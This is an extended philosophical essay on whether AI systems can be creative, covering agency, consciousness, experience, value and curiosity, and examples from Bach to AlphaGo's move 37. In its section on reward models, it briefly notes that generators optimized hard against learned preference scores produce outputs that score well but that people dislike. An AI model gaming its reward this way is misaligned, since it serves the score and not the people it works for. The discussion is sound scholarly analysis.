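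Defenders of intention can appeal to the requirement that the ability be the main cause. Suppose the person who knocks over the paints is a superb abstract painter. She has the ability but didn't exercise it, and the obvious explanation is that she wasn't trying to paint. Intention may therefore be part of what it is for a person to exercise a creative ability, and not just evidence that she has one. But this may not be true of every ability. People use their knowledge of English whenever they overhear a conversation, whether or not they mean to listen. The choice between the two accounts depends on whether creating is more like painting or more like overhearing, and Young's description of his songwriting suggests it is a bit of both.

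The proposal is also unclear about goals. Pearson and colleagues say that a creative system must work in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, but they also want to allow that evolution is creative. Evolution is non-random but has no goal. Requiring a goal would therefore exclude it, while requiring only that the process not be random would leave a condition that has little to do with purpose.

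### The phrase "creative AI"

Both arguments for the intentional agency condition depend heavily on what people are willing to call creative. Pearson and colleagues think that usage is changing, and they looked for evidence in two large collections of English text. They counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of books, from 1900 to 2022. "Creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They found a similar rise when they searched for the same phrases in online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022.

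They don't claim that this proves people consider AI creative. They admit that an author may use the phrase to deny that such a thing exists or to describe the debate neutrally, and that even a sincere use might not reflect a considered opinion. They would also like to see studies of other languages.

The amount of writing about AI also grew enormously in those years, so "creative AI" could have become more common even if writers had become no more willing to call AI creative. The share of mentions of "AI" that have "creative" in front of them would be more informative. The phrase can also mean AI for use in creative work, just as "creative software" usually means programs for designers. And the figures stop in 2022, so they include almost nothing written after the release of ChatGPT that November.

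A 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which Pearson and colleagues also discuss, bears more directly on the condition. People rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and those who gave higher ratings for one tended to give higher ratings for the other. People might answer this way because they think creativity requires agency or because they treat agency as evidence of creative ability, so the survey doesn't favour either side.

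Paul and Stokes would probably care less about how often people use a phrase than about how they defend it. In their example, Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative and Phil asks her why. She is likely to talk about how Pollock dripped and threw the paint, and what he was trying to do. If people who call a machine's song creative withdraw the word when they learn that nothing in the machine was trying to write a song, that would support the agency condition, however common the phrase "creative AI" becomes. Langland-Hassan and Helliwell clearly wouldn't withdraw it, since they call AI creative, or potentially creative, without thinking that it has to be an agent.

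### Could a machine meet the condition?

A machine's defender may not need to reject the condition if machines can act on purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one reason to think they can. He says we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. (The name comes from intentionality, or aboutness, and not just from intention.) For example, someone playing against a chess program may expect it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett thinks this is as legitimate for computers as it is for people, because nobody observes other people's beliefs and desires directly either. In both cases, the stance is justified because its predictions succeed.

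The intentional stance is more useful for some composing programs than for others. One could predict that Iamus will avoid six-note chords for one hand by supposing that it wants to spare the pianist, but it is just as easy to read the rule that forbids them. Nobody, however, could work out the song system's choice by following billions of connections. If the user adds that the singer has a range of only one octave, someone who treats the system as trying to write a singable song will expect it to reject the drafts with high notes. If such predictions keep succeeding as the request changes, then by Dennett's standard the system has that purpose.

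Critics reply that people are too ready to see purposes in machines. As Pearson and colleagues report, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy thinks people often credit code with agency when they don't understand it. Language models are a particular worry because they learn from text by people who did have purposes. An audience may predict very well what an actor will do on stage by treating him as a jealous husband, but he isn't jealous. The actor does have purposes of his own, though, such as giving a good performance, so the critic has to say whether the model has any purposes behind the ones it imitates.

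Adam Linson has extended Dennett's intentional stance to art. His "expressive stance" means, roughly, treating a work as something its maker is expressing, which requires more than the intentional stance does. A system writing a song about leaving home may reliably avoid high notes because the singer can't reach them, but that is no reason to think it is expressing anything about leaving home.

Other philosophers argue that a system can be an agent without being conscious, as long as it is goal-directed. Opponents insist that intentional action requires beliefs and desires, and that current AI has neither. According to Pearson and colleagues, Tom McClelland regards this dispute as a stalemate, because advocates of artificial creativity can say that agency doesn't require consciousness without giving anything up.

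The intention condition was supposed to exclude accidents and to ensure that someone is responsible for the product. Goal-directed behaviour is enough to exclude accidents, since a system that aims at a singable song and corrects its drafts doesn't produce one by accident. It is less clear that such behaviour is enough for responsibility. A guided missile corrects its course towards a target, but nobody holds the missile responsible for the damage. Helliwell thinks that purposive behaviour can meet whatever requirement of responsibility creativity involves, but if so, this responsibility must be much weaker than the kind that makes people deserve praise.

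These questions have become more practical because many recent systems are "agentic", meaning they run a language model in a loop. The model writes a plan, uses tools such as a search engine or a notation program, reads the results and revises its work. Such a plan is a goal that exists before the product and influences it, whereas a network that produces a picture in a single run has no evident goal of this kind.

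How strongly the forty drafts suggest agency depends on how the system chooses and revises them. If it picks a draft at random and then writes a justification, the choice has no purpose behind it, however good the justification sounds. If it scores the drafts with a fixed formula, it is more like Iamus, and the standard belongs to whoever wrote the formula. The case for agency is strongest if the system works out from the request what the song needs, compares the drafts on that basis and revises the most promising ones.

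The system's own explanation can't establish which of these happened. GPT-4 gave the wrong rhyme scheme when it explained its poem to Langland-Hassan. One test is to remove the repeated line from the winning draft and run the comparison again. If the system still chooses that draft and offers a new reason, the repeated line probably wasn't why it won. If it now prefers another draft, and similar changes have similar effects, the explanation describes something that influenced the choice.

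A system that passed such checks would meet the intentional agency condition on any account of purpose that concerns only what a system does and how it is organised. Getting its goal from a user wouldn't disqualify it, since, as Langland-Hassan notes, artists also work for patrons and directors. But a songwriter who takes a commission usually has preferences about songs that the commission didn't give her, whereas the system would presumably keep the worst of its forty songs just as readily if the user asked for that. If acting on purpose requires wanting the song to be good, and not just selecting for whatever the request specifies, then the system doesn't yet meet the condition, however many songs it drafts.

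## Experience

Wanting a song to be good, and not just selecting what a request specifies, may involve feeling something about it. In a 1949 lecture, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to accept that a machine could equal a brain until it composed a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt, and could "not only write it but know that it had written it". In the same passage, which Holyoak (2026) quotes, Jefferson denied that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same would be true of other people.

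Jefferson's demand combines several distinct claims. Someone who shares his doubts might think that creating must be a conscious process, that a work must draw on its maker's lived experience, or that a maker must be able to perceive the work as its audience does. A mathematician may be fully conscious while she proves a theorem that has nothing to do with her life. A composer who goes deaf still has lived experience to draw on but can't hear the result.

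### Faces in rocks

A museum in Japan collects rocks that happen to look like faces. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses them in The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI-art isn't art* (2022) to explain what he thinks is wrong with AI-generated pictures. A sculptor is conscious and can mean something by a face. Wind and rain aren't conscious, so they lack intentionality, and the faces they make therefore lack meaning. Hoel thinks the same is true of image generators such as DALL-E, which makes their pictures an illusion of art. (As Langland-Hassan notes, Hoel uses "intentionality" to mean something like purpose, not aboutness.)

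Comparing a trained generator's pictures to a face produced by erosion is only partly fair, because the face is a coincidence and the pictures are not. Langland-Hassan made this point with his example of the tuned guitar. Hoel himself was impressed that DALL-E drew Gollum much as an illustrator might after reading *The Hobbit*, and not just as he looks in the films.

Hoel mainly fears losing art as communication between minds, which he traces back to the hand paintings in Chauvet cave. That is a good reason to care whether a picture's maker was conscious, but it concerns art, not creativity in general. Velcro was a creative invention even if de Mestral wasn't using it to express his feelings. Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, sets out a longer argument that if creativity requires consciousness and AI lacks consciousness, then AI lacks creativity, and that if art requires creativity,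 AI can't have produced art. Hoel argues directly from a lack of consciousness to a lack of meaning, so he doesn't establish that creativity requires consciousness.

He also compares AI pictures to forgeries. Even if nobody could tell a forged Leonardo from a real one, people would value the real one more, so they care about more than how a work looks. But a forger is conscious, and a forged Leonardo still lacks the right history. The comparison therefore doesn't show that consciousness is the part of a picture's history that makes it creative.

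People can call AI creative without assuming that it is conscious. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which most people in the United States did not believe that AI was conscious, and they point out that several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly assuming that it is not conscious. Hoel can answer that these philosophers are mistaken, but then he can't rely on what people ordinarily mean by "creative".

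### How a new idea feels

Bence Nanay's argument that creativity depends on conscious experience covers science and invention as well as art. In *An experiential account of creativity*, Nanay argues that creative thinking differs from other thinking in how the thinker experiences it, not in any mechanism such as recombining old ideas or transforming a conceptual space. *What Is Creative Imagining?* lists among Nanay's conditions that the creator experiences the outcome as something she had not previously taken to be possible, and that she really had not.

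Suppose two students combine the same two theorems to get the same proof. One had always assumed the theorems would fit together and was only checking, while the other had never thought it possible. Nanay can explain why only the second student was being creative, a difference that a description of the combination leaves out.

George Harrison thought he had written something new in "My Sweet Lord", but in 1976 an American judge found that he had unconsciously copied "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons. Nanay's requirement that the experience be veridical correctly excludes the copied tune. "Yesterday" is a harder case for his account. Paul McCartney woke up with the melody, assumed he had heard it somewhere, and spent weeks asking people whether they recognised it. Since he didn't experience the melody as new, Nanay seems committed to denying that the process behind it was creative. Nanay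 could say that it became creative when McCartney realised that the tune was his own, but by then McCartney had already composed it.

Nanay's account may also owe much of its appeal to the requirement that the idea really be new to its creator. Whether she had previously thought it possible is a fact about her earlier beliefs, and a program could check something similar by comparing an output with a record of the options it had considered. Nanay would reply that the program doesn't experience the output as new. He would then have to explain why the experience matters as well as the fact, and McCartney's mistake suggests that it doesn't always.

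### Ideas that come unbidden

In the early 1880s, the mathematician Henri Poincaré was working on what he called Fuchsian functions when he left for a geological excursion. He had not been thinking about the problem when, as he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He later suggested that his unconscious mind had tried huge numbers of combinations, and that only those that appealed to his sense of mathematical beauty had reached consciousness.

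The songwriter Paul Simon describes something similar. Langland-Hassan quotes him as saying that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, because once he knows he is supposed to produce lines, he produces predictable ones or none. Langland-Hassan concludes that creativity doesn't require consciousness and that consciousness sometimes gets in the way.

In *Creativity before consciousness*, Wiggins proposes a mechanism for this, based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialised processes work in parallel outside awareness and compete for access to a shared "workspace". Whatever gets in becomes available to all the other processes, which makes it conscious. Wiggins suggests that musical ideas form before they reach the workspace, so an idea can exist before its creator is aware of it. He refers to a letter attributed to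 Mozart describing how ideas came to him, but most scholars consider it a forgery. Poincaré's story is genuine, though he published it more than twenty years after the event.

Experiments on incubation, which means setting a problem aside before returning to it, give better evidence than anecdotes. Typically, one group works on a problem continuously, while another spends the same time on it but takes a break in the middle. Sio and Ormerod combined many such studies in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009) and found that breaks helped on average. Breaks helped more when the task called for many different ideas or when people had prepared for longer, and less when people spent the break on something demanding. That last result fits the idea that unconscious work needs spare mental capacity. But a break may also help because people rest, forget a wrong approach, or consciously think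 about the problem when their minds wander. The experiments therefore don't show that an unconscious search finds the answers.

Even if it does, Langland-Hassan's conclusion doesn't follow, because creativity could still require consciousness at other steps. Poincaré had worked hard on the functions before his trip, recognised the idea when it arrived, and verified it when he got home. Simon hears a line and decides whether to keep it. The evidence counts against the claim that every step of a creative process must be conscious, but neither Hoel nor Nanay needs that claim. Poincaré's story even fits Nanay's view quite well, because the idea that came to him on the step of an omnibus is a good example of something its creator experiences as new.

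Those who think the creative process requires consciousness still have to explain what consciousness contributes. It might help in choosing a problem, recognising a promising idea or checking it, but a system might do each of these without feeling anything. Aru (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the internal processes of creativity*, describes an experiential component of creativity and concludes that human and artificial processes differ even when their products are similar. Fessenko, in *Can Artificial Intelligence (Re)define Creativity?*, includes the "raw feel" of creating among the essentials of creativity. But experience could be part of human creativity without being necessary for creativity in general.

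### Songs and suffering

In January 2023, the songwriter Nick Cave replied in his newsletter to a fan who had sent him a song that ChatGPT had written in Cave's style. Cave hated it, and wrote that songs come out of suffering, that "data doesn't suffer", and that the chatbot had been nowhere and endured nothing.

Cave's complaint resembles the expression theories of art. In *What Is Art?* (1897), Leo Tolstoy defined art as an activity in which one person consciously conveys to others feelings he has experienced, and they come to feel them too. Hoel quotes Tolstoy's criticism that art schools could teach students only to transmit other artists' feelings in the way those artists had. Many people dislike generative models for much the same reason.

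In *The Principles of Art* (1938), R. G. Collingwood disagreed with Tolstoy about where the artist starts. Collingwood's artist is at first aware only of a confused agitation and finds out what she feels by expressing it, rather than having a feeling she has already identified and wants to pass on. Cave explained that by suffering he meant the inner struggle of creating, which makes him closer to Collingwood than to Tolstoy. On this view, the experience that matters can happen while the songwriter is at work, without any particular misfortune beforehand.

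Drawing on lived experience is plainly too strong a condition to place on all creativity. Poincaré's discovery didn't express anything that had happened to him. No one needs to know about Bach's life to explain the crab canon in his *Musical Offering*, in which one player reads the melody forwards while another reads it backwards. Tolstoy and Collingwood could reply that their theories concern only art, and Tolstoy applied his strictly enough to deny that Beethoven's Ninth Symphony was good art. But even someone who agreed with him would hardly infer that Beethoven wasn't creative.

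Fiction is a harder test, because novels are about experience. In 1895 Stephen Crane published *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a frightened soldier in the American Civil War. He was born six years after the war ended and had never seen a battle, yet some veterans assumed he had fought. Crane had read soldiers' accounts, and he said he got his sense of the rage of conflict on the football field.

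A defender of lived experience can say that Crane knew fear and aggression at first hand from the football field and invented only the circumstances. This makes the condition more plausible but much weaker, since almost everyone has been afraid. It would still exclude a language model that feels nothing, even one that has processed far more soldiers' accounts than Crane read. If the defender thinks Crane's experience of football made the novel better, a machine's equally good war novel would be evidence against the condition. If she thinks it made no difference to the book, she has to explain why it matters to creativity.

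Langland-Hassan has some sympathy for a related requirement, that creative work express an individual perspective. He thinks this may be what AI lacks, if it lacks anything of this kind that is essential to creativity, because people are interested in what a work reveals about its maker. Carefully chosen training data might give the impression of such a perspective, but an impression wouldn't satisfy Tolstoy or Cave. A model trained on one bereaved man's letters might write in a consistent and moving voice without having suffered his loss.

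### Composing without hearing

By the first performance of the Ninth Symphony in 1824, Beethoven was so deaf that, according to one story, a singer had to turn him round to see the applause. He went on to write his late quartets. A creator evidently doesn't need to be able to perceive the finished work as its audience does. But Beethoven had grown up hearing music, and he could imagine how a score would sound.

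Beethoven could imagine music he couldn't hear. By contrast, the animator Glen Keane, who drew the heroine of *The Little Mermaid*, has aphantasia, an inability to form mental pictures, but he can see a drawing as he works on it.

Suppose a composer who has been deaf from birth learns harmony from textbooks and scores. She knows that a dominant chord makes listeners expect the home key, and people tell her which of her passages they find moving. If she wrote a fine and original chorale, it would be harsh to deny that she was creative. In the musical version of the Chinese room, the man who follows rules for harmonising chorales can't hear his work either. The two differ in what they understand, since he doesn't even know that his marks stand for sounds.

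A model trained only on scores is more like this composer than Beethoven, so a defender of machine creativity should appeal to her case rather than his. The defender would then have to show that the model shares her understanding, which is the problem Searle raised.

Langland-Hassan suggests that generative networks might have mental imagery. He borrows a definition of imagery as perceptual processing that isn't triggered by corresponding stimulation of the senses. He thinks a generative network could meet this definition because it reuses connections first trained to recognise things. Not every network does this, since the generator and the detector in his example of goat pictures are separate. The definition also doesn't cover how anything feels, so a network could satisfy it without hearing anything in the sense Jefferson cared about.

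### A Bach who feels nothing

In philosophy, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal experience, so there is nothing it is like to be a zombie. A zombie duplicate of Bach would lose both parents before he was ten, write the *St Matthew Passion*, cross out the same bars as Bach, and tell people that the music moved him.

A formal theorist has to say that the duplicate is exactly as creative as Bach, because the duplicate carries out the same operations on the same structures. Pearson and colleagues should agree, since the duplicate has the same ability. Hoel has to treat the duplicate's *Passion* like a rock that resembles a face, although the duplicate weighs every note as carefully as Bach did. If Nanay is right, the duplicate's composing isn't creative, even though it works by the same mechanism as Bach's.

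Expression theorists have to decide what they mean by experience. If lived experience is just the events of a life, the duplicate has as much of it as Bach, since he too buried his parents. But he felt no grief, so he had no feeling to convey, as Tolstoy's theory requires, or to clarify, as Collingwood's does. Anyone who requires makers to perceive their work as an audience does faces a similar choice. The duplicate can tell a wrong note from a right one as well as any listener, but he has no conscious experience of hearing either.

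*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes a functionalist perspective, which concerns outputs, from an ontological one, which concerns the process behind them. A physical duplicate of Bach that lacked experience would match his outputs and every physical detail of his process. Anyone who denies that the duplicate is creative must therefore require experience itself, not anything it enables a composer to do.

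If a duplicate of Bach that felt nothing could write the same scores, those who require experience can't say that feeling matters because it leads to better music. They have to value it for its own sake, as Tolstoy does when he treats art as a way of sharing feelings. Their opponents have to accept that a composer who felt nothing could write the *St Matthew Passion* and be as creative as Bach. This is easier to accept if creativity and expression are different things, because the duplicate could then be as inventive as Bach while expressing nothing. Audiences who wept at its music would be wrong only about whether its composer had felt anything.

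Many philosophers think that an exact copy of Bach without experience is impossible. If experience consists in physical or functional states, the copy would feel what Bach felt, so the example couldn't show what creativity is like without experience. This gives little reason to think that present machines have experience, because none of them duplicates a human brain physically or in how it is organised.

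### Purpose without feeling

When the duplicate crosses out a bar because it spoils the bass line, philosophers who agree about everything he does will still disagree about whether he means to improve the piece. Some will say he does, since the idea of a better bass line guides what he writes. Others will say that he can't want anything and so can't mean to do anything.

The dispute over whether agency requires consciousness ends in the stalemate that the philosopher Tom McClelland found in arguments about AI, in a 2026 article that Pearson and colleagues discuss. An advocate of artificial creativity can deny that agency requires consciousness without giving anything up, but the denial gives a critic no reason to change her mind. Pearson and colleagues avoid the dispute by dropping the requirement of intentional agency, which critics who think that creativity requires an agent will not accept.

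Purpose might be explained without starting from consciousness. In a 2017 paper, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton asked why creative programs do what they do, and found that the reason usually traces back to the programmer. They argued that a system can have purposes of its own if it has to maintain itself. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, a 2021 review by Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues, calls the relevant kind of body "organismic". A system with such a body maintains its own organisation and boundary through processes that produce the system itself, as a living cell maintains its membrane.

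Having a body isn't enough, since a robot may push things around and look like an animal without maintaining itself in this way. Guckelsberger and colleagues also exclude simulated organisms, because they think only physical forces pose a real threat to a system. They reviewed eleven years of papers from the main conference on computational creativity and found organismic embodiment in only four, of which only the 2017 paper discussed it for machines.

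The embodied view can explain what seemed to be missing from the system that drafted forty songs, which would presumably keep its worst as readily as its best. A bacterium that swam away from food as readily as towards it would die, so food is good for the bacterium itself and not just for a designer. It is less clear how staying alive leads to a purpose such as writing a good song, since people often go without food and sleep to write songs. A robot that repaired its own shell and also wrote songs on request might have a purpose of its own in making the repairs but not in writing the songs.

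The critic in McClelland's stalemate doesn't have to concede either, since a cell may maintain itself without feeling anything. But the embodied view separates having goals of one's own from having feelings, and engineers might build a machine with its own goals before anyone knows how to tell whether it has feelings.

### Whether AI systems are conscious

In a note to his 2022 essay, Hoel gave reasons for thinking that DALL-E was not conscious, though he admitted that nobody could prove it. The leading neuroscientific theories associate consciousness with features DALL-E lacked, such as a global workspace and connections that feed activity back to earlier stages. DALL-E also ran only when someone typed a request. The point about the workspace is weaker now, at least as a claim about AI in general, because in July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure in an AI model that resembles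 a global workspace.

This resemblance is evidence of consciousness only if global workspace theory is correct, and the theory has several rivals. Researchers developed it to explain human brains, so it doesn't specify how similar a machine's workspace would have to be. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) also distinguishes functional consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A structure that makes information available throughout a system would be evidence of functional consciousness, but functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness comes with it.

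The systems' statements about themselves are little help in judging whether they have experiences. Langland-Hassan reports that GPT-4 fervently denies being conscious, but its developers had restricted it to discourage users from thinking that it was. Bing's chatbot, by contrast, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. The Google researcher Blake Lemoine became convinced that the language model LaMDA was sentient, and he lost his job after telling the *Washington Post*. A language model can pick up declarations of love from its training text, just as it picks up signs of purpose, whether or not it feels anything.

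The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that there can be no definitive answer yet on whether AI could be conscious, because researchers don't agree on what would be minimally sufficient for consciousness. In *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness* (2024), McClelland argues that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. He thinks that biological views, which are sceptical about conscious machines, and functional views, which are sympathetic to the idea, both go beyond the evidence.

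If McClelland is right, requiring experience doesn't justify the confident conclusion that machines can't be creative. Hoel and Cave can say that a machine that feels nothing has nothing to express, but they can't be sure that any particular machine feels nothing. Someone who thinks creativity requires experience and accepts McClelland's agnosticism should also be agnostic about whether an otherwise qualified machine is creative, however good its songs are.

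## Value

People can agree that a program plays chess well, or that its proof is correct, without deciding whether the program feels anything, so value seems to be a requirement that machines could meet. But "creativity requires value" can mean that the product must be good, that evaluation must guide the process, or that the creator must care whether the product is good. These are separate requirements. A doodle can turn out well although nobody judged it along the way, and a program can pick the best of its drafts without caring about any of them.

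### Worthless and wicked inventions

The usual argument for requiring a creative product to be good is that original nonsense, such as a random string of letters, isn't creative because it is worthless. But producing a random string also takes no skill, which could be why it isn't creative. To tell which explanation is right, we need a case where someone used great ingenuity to make something bad.

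Torture and murder are the stock examples used to argue that creativity doesn't require value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas De Quincey's satirical essay of 1827, which praises a murderer for his design, grouping, light and shade. If a new torture method can be creative and has no value, creativity doesn't require value. David Novitz denies that such methods are creative, which is hard to believe, since "evil creativity" isn't a contradiction. Paisley Livingston requires only that the product be an effective means to its intended end. Gaut requires that it be good of its kind, a condition that a new arrangement of blades and pulleys can meet by being good as a method of torture, without being good.

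Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once, before they have suffered enough to satisfy its inventor. It is no good even as torture, gives the inventor no pleasure and achieves nothing he wanted. They think it may still be creative if it is new and he produced it in the right way.

A machine that kills instantly by an ingenious mechanism is presumably good as a method of execution, and people who call it creative may be admiring the mechanism. If the pulleys jammed and the blades missed, it would be closer to original nonsense. Gaut could reply that the device is good as a method of execution, but only by letting it change kinds after it has failed. Almost anything would then be good of some kind, since even a random string of letters is good as a random string. He needs a way to fix the relevant kind, and the natural way is to ask what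 the maker was trying to make. If the maker is a machine without purposes, the kind has to come from somewhere else, such as the rules of a game or the wording of a request.

Failed theories seem to support Hills and Bird better than failed machines do. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the distances between the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. The theory was wrong, and as astronomy it was not good of its kind, but it would be odd to call it uncreative. Nobody has to establish that it was beautiful, or that it led Kepler to better ideas, before seeing that it was creative. The condition on the product is therefore probably too strong if it requires success. It is more plausible if it requires only that something in the product be worth admiring.

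Dustin Stokes objects instead that adding "valuable" to a definition of creativity is uninformative, just as being told that a carburettor is useful doesn't explain what it is or how it works. Defenders of the value condition compare "creative" to "progress", which also implies that a change is for the better. A definition can include that implication without explaining anything.

None of this requires aesthetic value in particular. Poincaré thought a sense of beauty selected the ideas that reached his consciousness, and the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that there was no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics. These are at most claims about how mathematicians search and what they keep. Velcro was a creative invention, and it is valuable because it fastens things. Outside art, beauty may guide a creator or be a bonus, but a creative product does not need it.

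### Measuring beauty

A process guided by evaluation needs a standard. Wiggins did not specify the content of his evaluation rules. If value depended only on form, a program could apply the standard as easily as it applies rules of harmony.

The English critic Clive Bell came close to saying that the value of a work of art lies in its form. In *Art* (1914) he asked what the windows at Chartres, a Persian bowl and Cézanne's paintings have in common, and answered "significant form", meaning lines and colours related in a way that stirs a special aesthetic emotion. Bell thought viewers need no knowledge of life to feel this emotion, so his view of painting resembles Hanslick's view of music. But his only test for significant form was whether a sensitive person feels the emotion, and he identified the emotion as the one that significant form causes. This circularity may not trouble someone who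 has the feeling, but it gives a program that lacks the feeling no way to recognise significant form.

The American mathematician George Birkhoff did supply a rule. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) he proposed

M = O / C,

where O is the order in an object, C is its complexity and M is its aesthetic value compared with other objects of the same class. For polygons, C is the number of straight lines on which the sides lie. O is a sum of points for features that Birkhoff thought people find satisfying, less deductions for faults such as very small angles. A square resting on one side gets

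- 1 point for symmetry about a vertical axis;
- 1 point for looking balanced;
- 2 points for rotational symmetry, half the number of positions in which it looks the same during a full turn; and
- 2 points because all its sides are horizontal or vertical.

The square has no deductions, so O is 6, C is 4 and M is 1.5. A rectangle looks the same in only two positions as it rotates, so it earns one point fewer than the square and scores 5/4, or 1.25. An equilateral triangle gets no points for horizontal and vertical sides and scores 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

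Birkhoff ranked ninety polygons by his measure M, which divides order by complexity. The square came first, but few people would choose a plain square as decoration. The formula also gives the same score to every rectangle of ordinary proportions, although designers have argued for centuries about which proportions look best. Dividing by complexity favours the simplest orderly thing available, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck later argued that people's preferences fit order *multiplied* by complexity better. A program that used M to choose among the ninety polygons would pick the square every time, whereas Schmidhuber's reward at least falls once there is nothing left to learn.

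Birkhoff chose the features and their weights himself, by reflecting on what he and others liked. His formula shows that somebody can roughly approximate human taste in formal terms, not that value is formal. Even for shapes this simple, the approximation isn't very good.

### Learning what people like

Engineers now usually get the approximation from data. They show people two answers to the same question, or two pictures for the same prompt, and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a second network, called a reward model, to give each output a score. In the most common version, the scores a and b of two outputs imply a probability that people will prefer the first:

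P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. The engineers then adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from what it produced before. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about nine hundred comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise much more easily than define.

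This solves Birkhoff's problem of having to list the features in advance, but the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to the ones people compared. A generator optimized hard enough for high scores tends to produce outputs that score well but that people dislike. The model also combines the tastes of many raters, so a picture that half of them love and half of them hate gets a middling score.

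The origin of a standard can't settle whether it is the machine's own, since a violin student also gets most of her taste from her teachers. What she can do with that taste matters more. She can use it when no teacher is listening, and she can later decide that her teacher was wrong about vibrato, perhaps because of something else he taught her to value. A tuned generator can do the first, since tuning still affects its output long after the raters have finished. The second is much harder to find. If people want the generator to have different taste, they collect new ratings and tune it again. One could build a system that revised its reward model when the model's scores conflicted with each other, and the case for calling the resulting standard its own would be much stronger.

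### Curiosity

Someone might apply even their own standard without caring about the result. Lindsay Brainard (2023) argues that one kind of caring, curiosity, is essential to creativity. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, she first considers novelty, value and agency as conditions. She allows that AI models may have a claim to the first two but denies that they have the necessary agency. This discussion leads her to add curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods, such as knowledge and understanding. She argues that contemporary models lack curiosity too, so it is a mistake to credit them with the sort of creativity people prize in one another.

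Some programs do have something that engineers call curiosity. A program that learns by trial and error normally gets a reward for success, such as points in a game. An exploration bonus adds a reward for reaching situations the program can't yet predict:

total reward = points + b × prediction error,

where b determines how much the bonus counts. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave a program no points at all, only the bonus, and it still learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. Dying early sends the player back to places it already knows, so the program had a reason to stay alive.

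A reward for prediction error arguably counts as curiosity because it sends the program towards what it doesn't know, even without any other reward, and fades as the program learns. One objection is that prediction error is not an epistemic good. Researchers found that a television showing random images in a program's maze could distract the program from the way out, because random images never become predictable. A curious person might also watch for a while, but she would soon see that there was nothing to find out. Schmidhuber's reward avoids this problem because it is for improvement in the program's model, which is much closer to Brainard's definition. Brainard could still object that the program pursues a number its designers attached to learning. But evolution presumably attached pleasure to learning in people, so the objection can't rest only on the motive having been installed.

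Creators probably don't all need curiosity, either. For several years Bach had a new cantata due almost every week, and a composer in his position might want only to please God, the congregation or an employer. Brainard's defenders could say that anyone who tries out a countersubject wants to know how it will work. That is probably true of most composers, but it makes the epistemic good rather small. A program that tests its own drafts also searches for that information. Caring about the *work* seems a more natural requirement, and a bonus for exploring doesn't make a program care about the work.

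### Schoenberg and the audience of 1913

On 31 March 1913, a riot broke out in Vienna during an orchestral song by Alban Berg, at a concert Schoenberg was conducting. A reward model trained on that audience's ratings would have learned to avoid music like Berg's. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly opens *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) with the riot, which he thinks marks a limit on what any algorithm can do.

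Kelly holds that an innovation is creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good, and that the highest kind of creativity changes what the community counts as good. He grants that a program could modify its own rules and produce music as strange as Schoenberg's. But Schoenberg's listeners came to hear in his music a vision of what the modern world should be. Schoenberg needn't have had that vision consciously, as long as people can interpret the music as responding to what the times required. Kelly argues that people can't properly interpret a machine's music in this way because an algorithm is not a moral agent, so its greatest work would be like *Othello* typed by a monkey.

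Like the spilled paint, the monkey is a bad comparison, because a program that reliably writes good music isn't lucky. Kelly's argument therefore has to rest on interpretation, which supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Suppose a program invented a way of organising notes, composers took it up, and fifty years later conservatories taught it. The standard for good music would then have changed. Kelly would have to say that these people were wrong to hear a vision in the program's music, and he says that if people came to credit machines with genius, it would be because "we will have denigrated ourselves". So he is claiming that a machine couldn't deserve credit for changing the standard, even if composers adopted its method and conservatories taught it.

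That more modest claim has some merit. Photography helped change what people wanted from painting, since a likeness was no longer hard to get, but nobody thinks the camera was a great innovator in painting. So causing a standard to change is not sufficient for creativity. It is not necessary for creativity in general either. As Boden says, Mozart mostly explored styles he had inherited, and Kelly himself limits the argument to "radical" creativity.

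### Move 37

Some domains have an undisputed standard of value, such as winning in Go. In the second game of its match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage. It estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about one in ten thousand. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

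The program had learned from human games to predict what people tend to play, and then improved by playing against itself. A separate network learned from millions of positions in those games against itself to estimate which side would win. The program therefore had a measure of human taste in its prediction of human moves, but it chose this move despite that prediction. The aim of winning came from the rules of Go, but the judgment that this move served the aim came from the program's own experience of play. This is a very clear case of evaluation in the process, as opposed to caring about the result.

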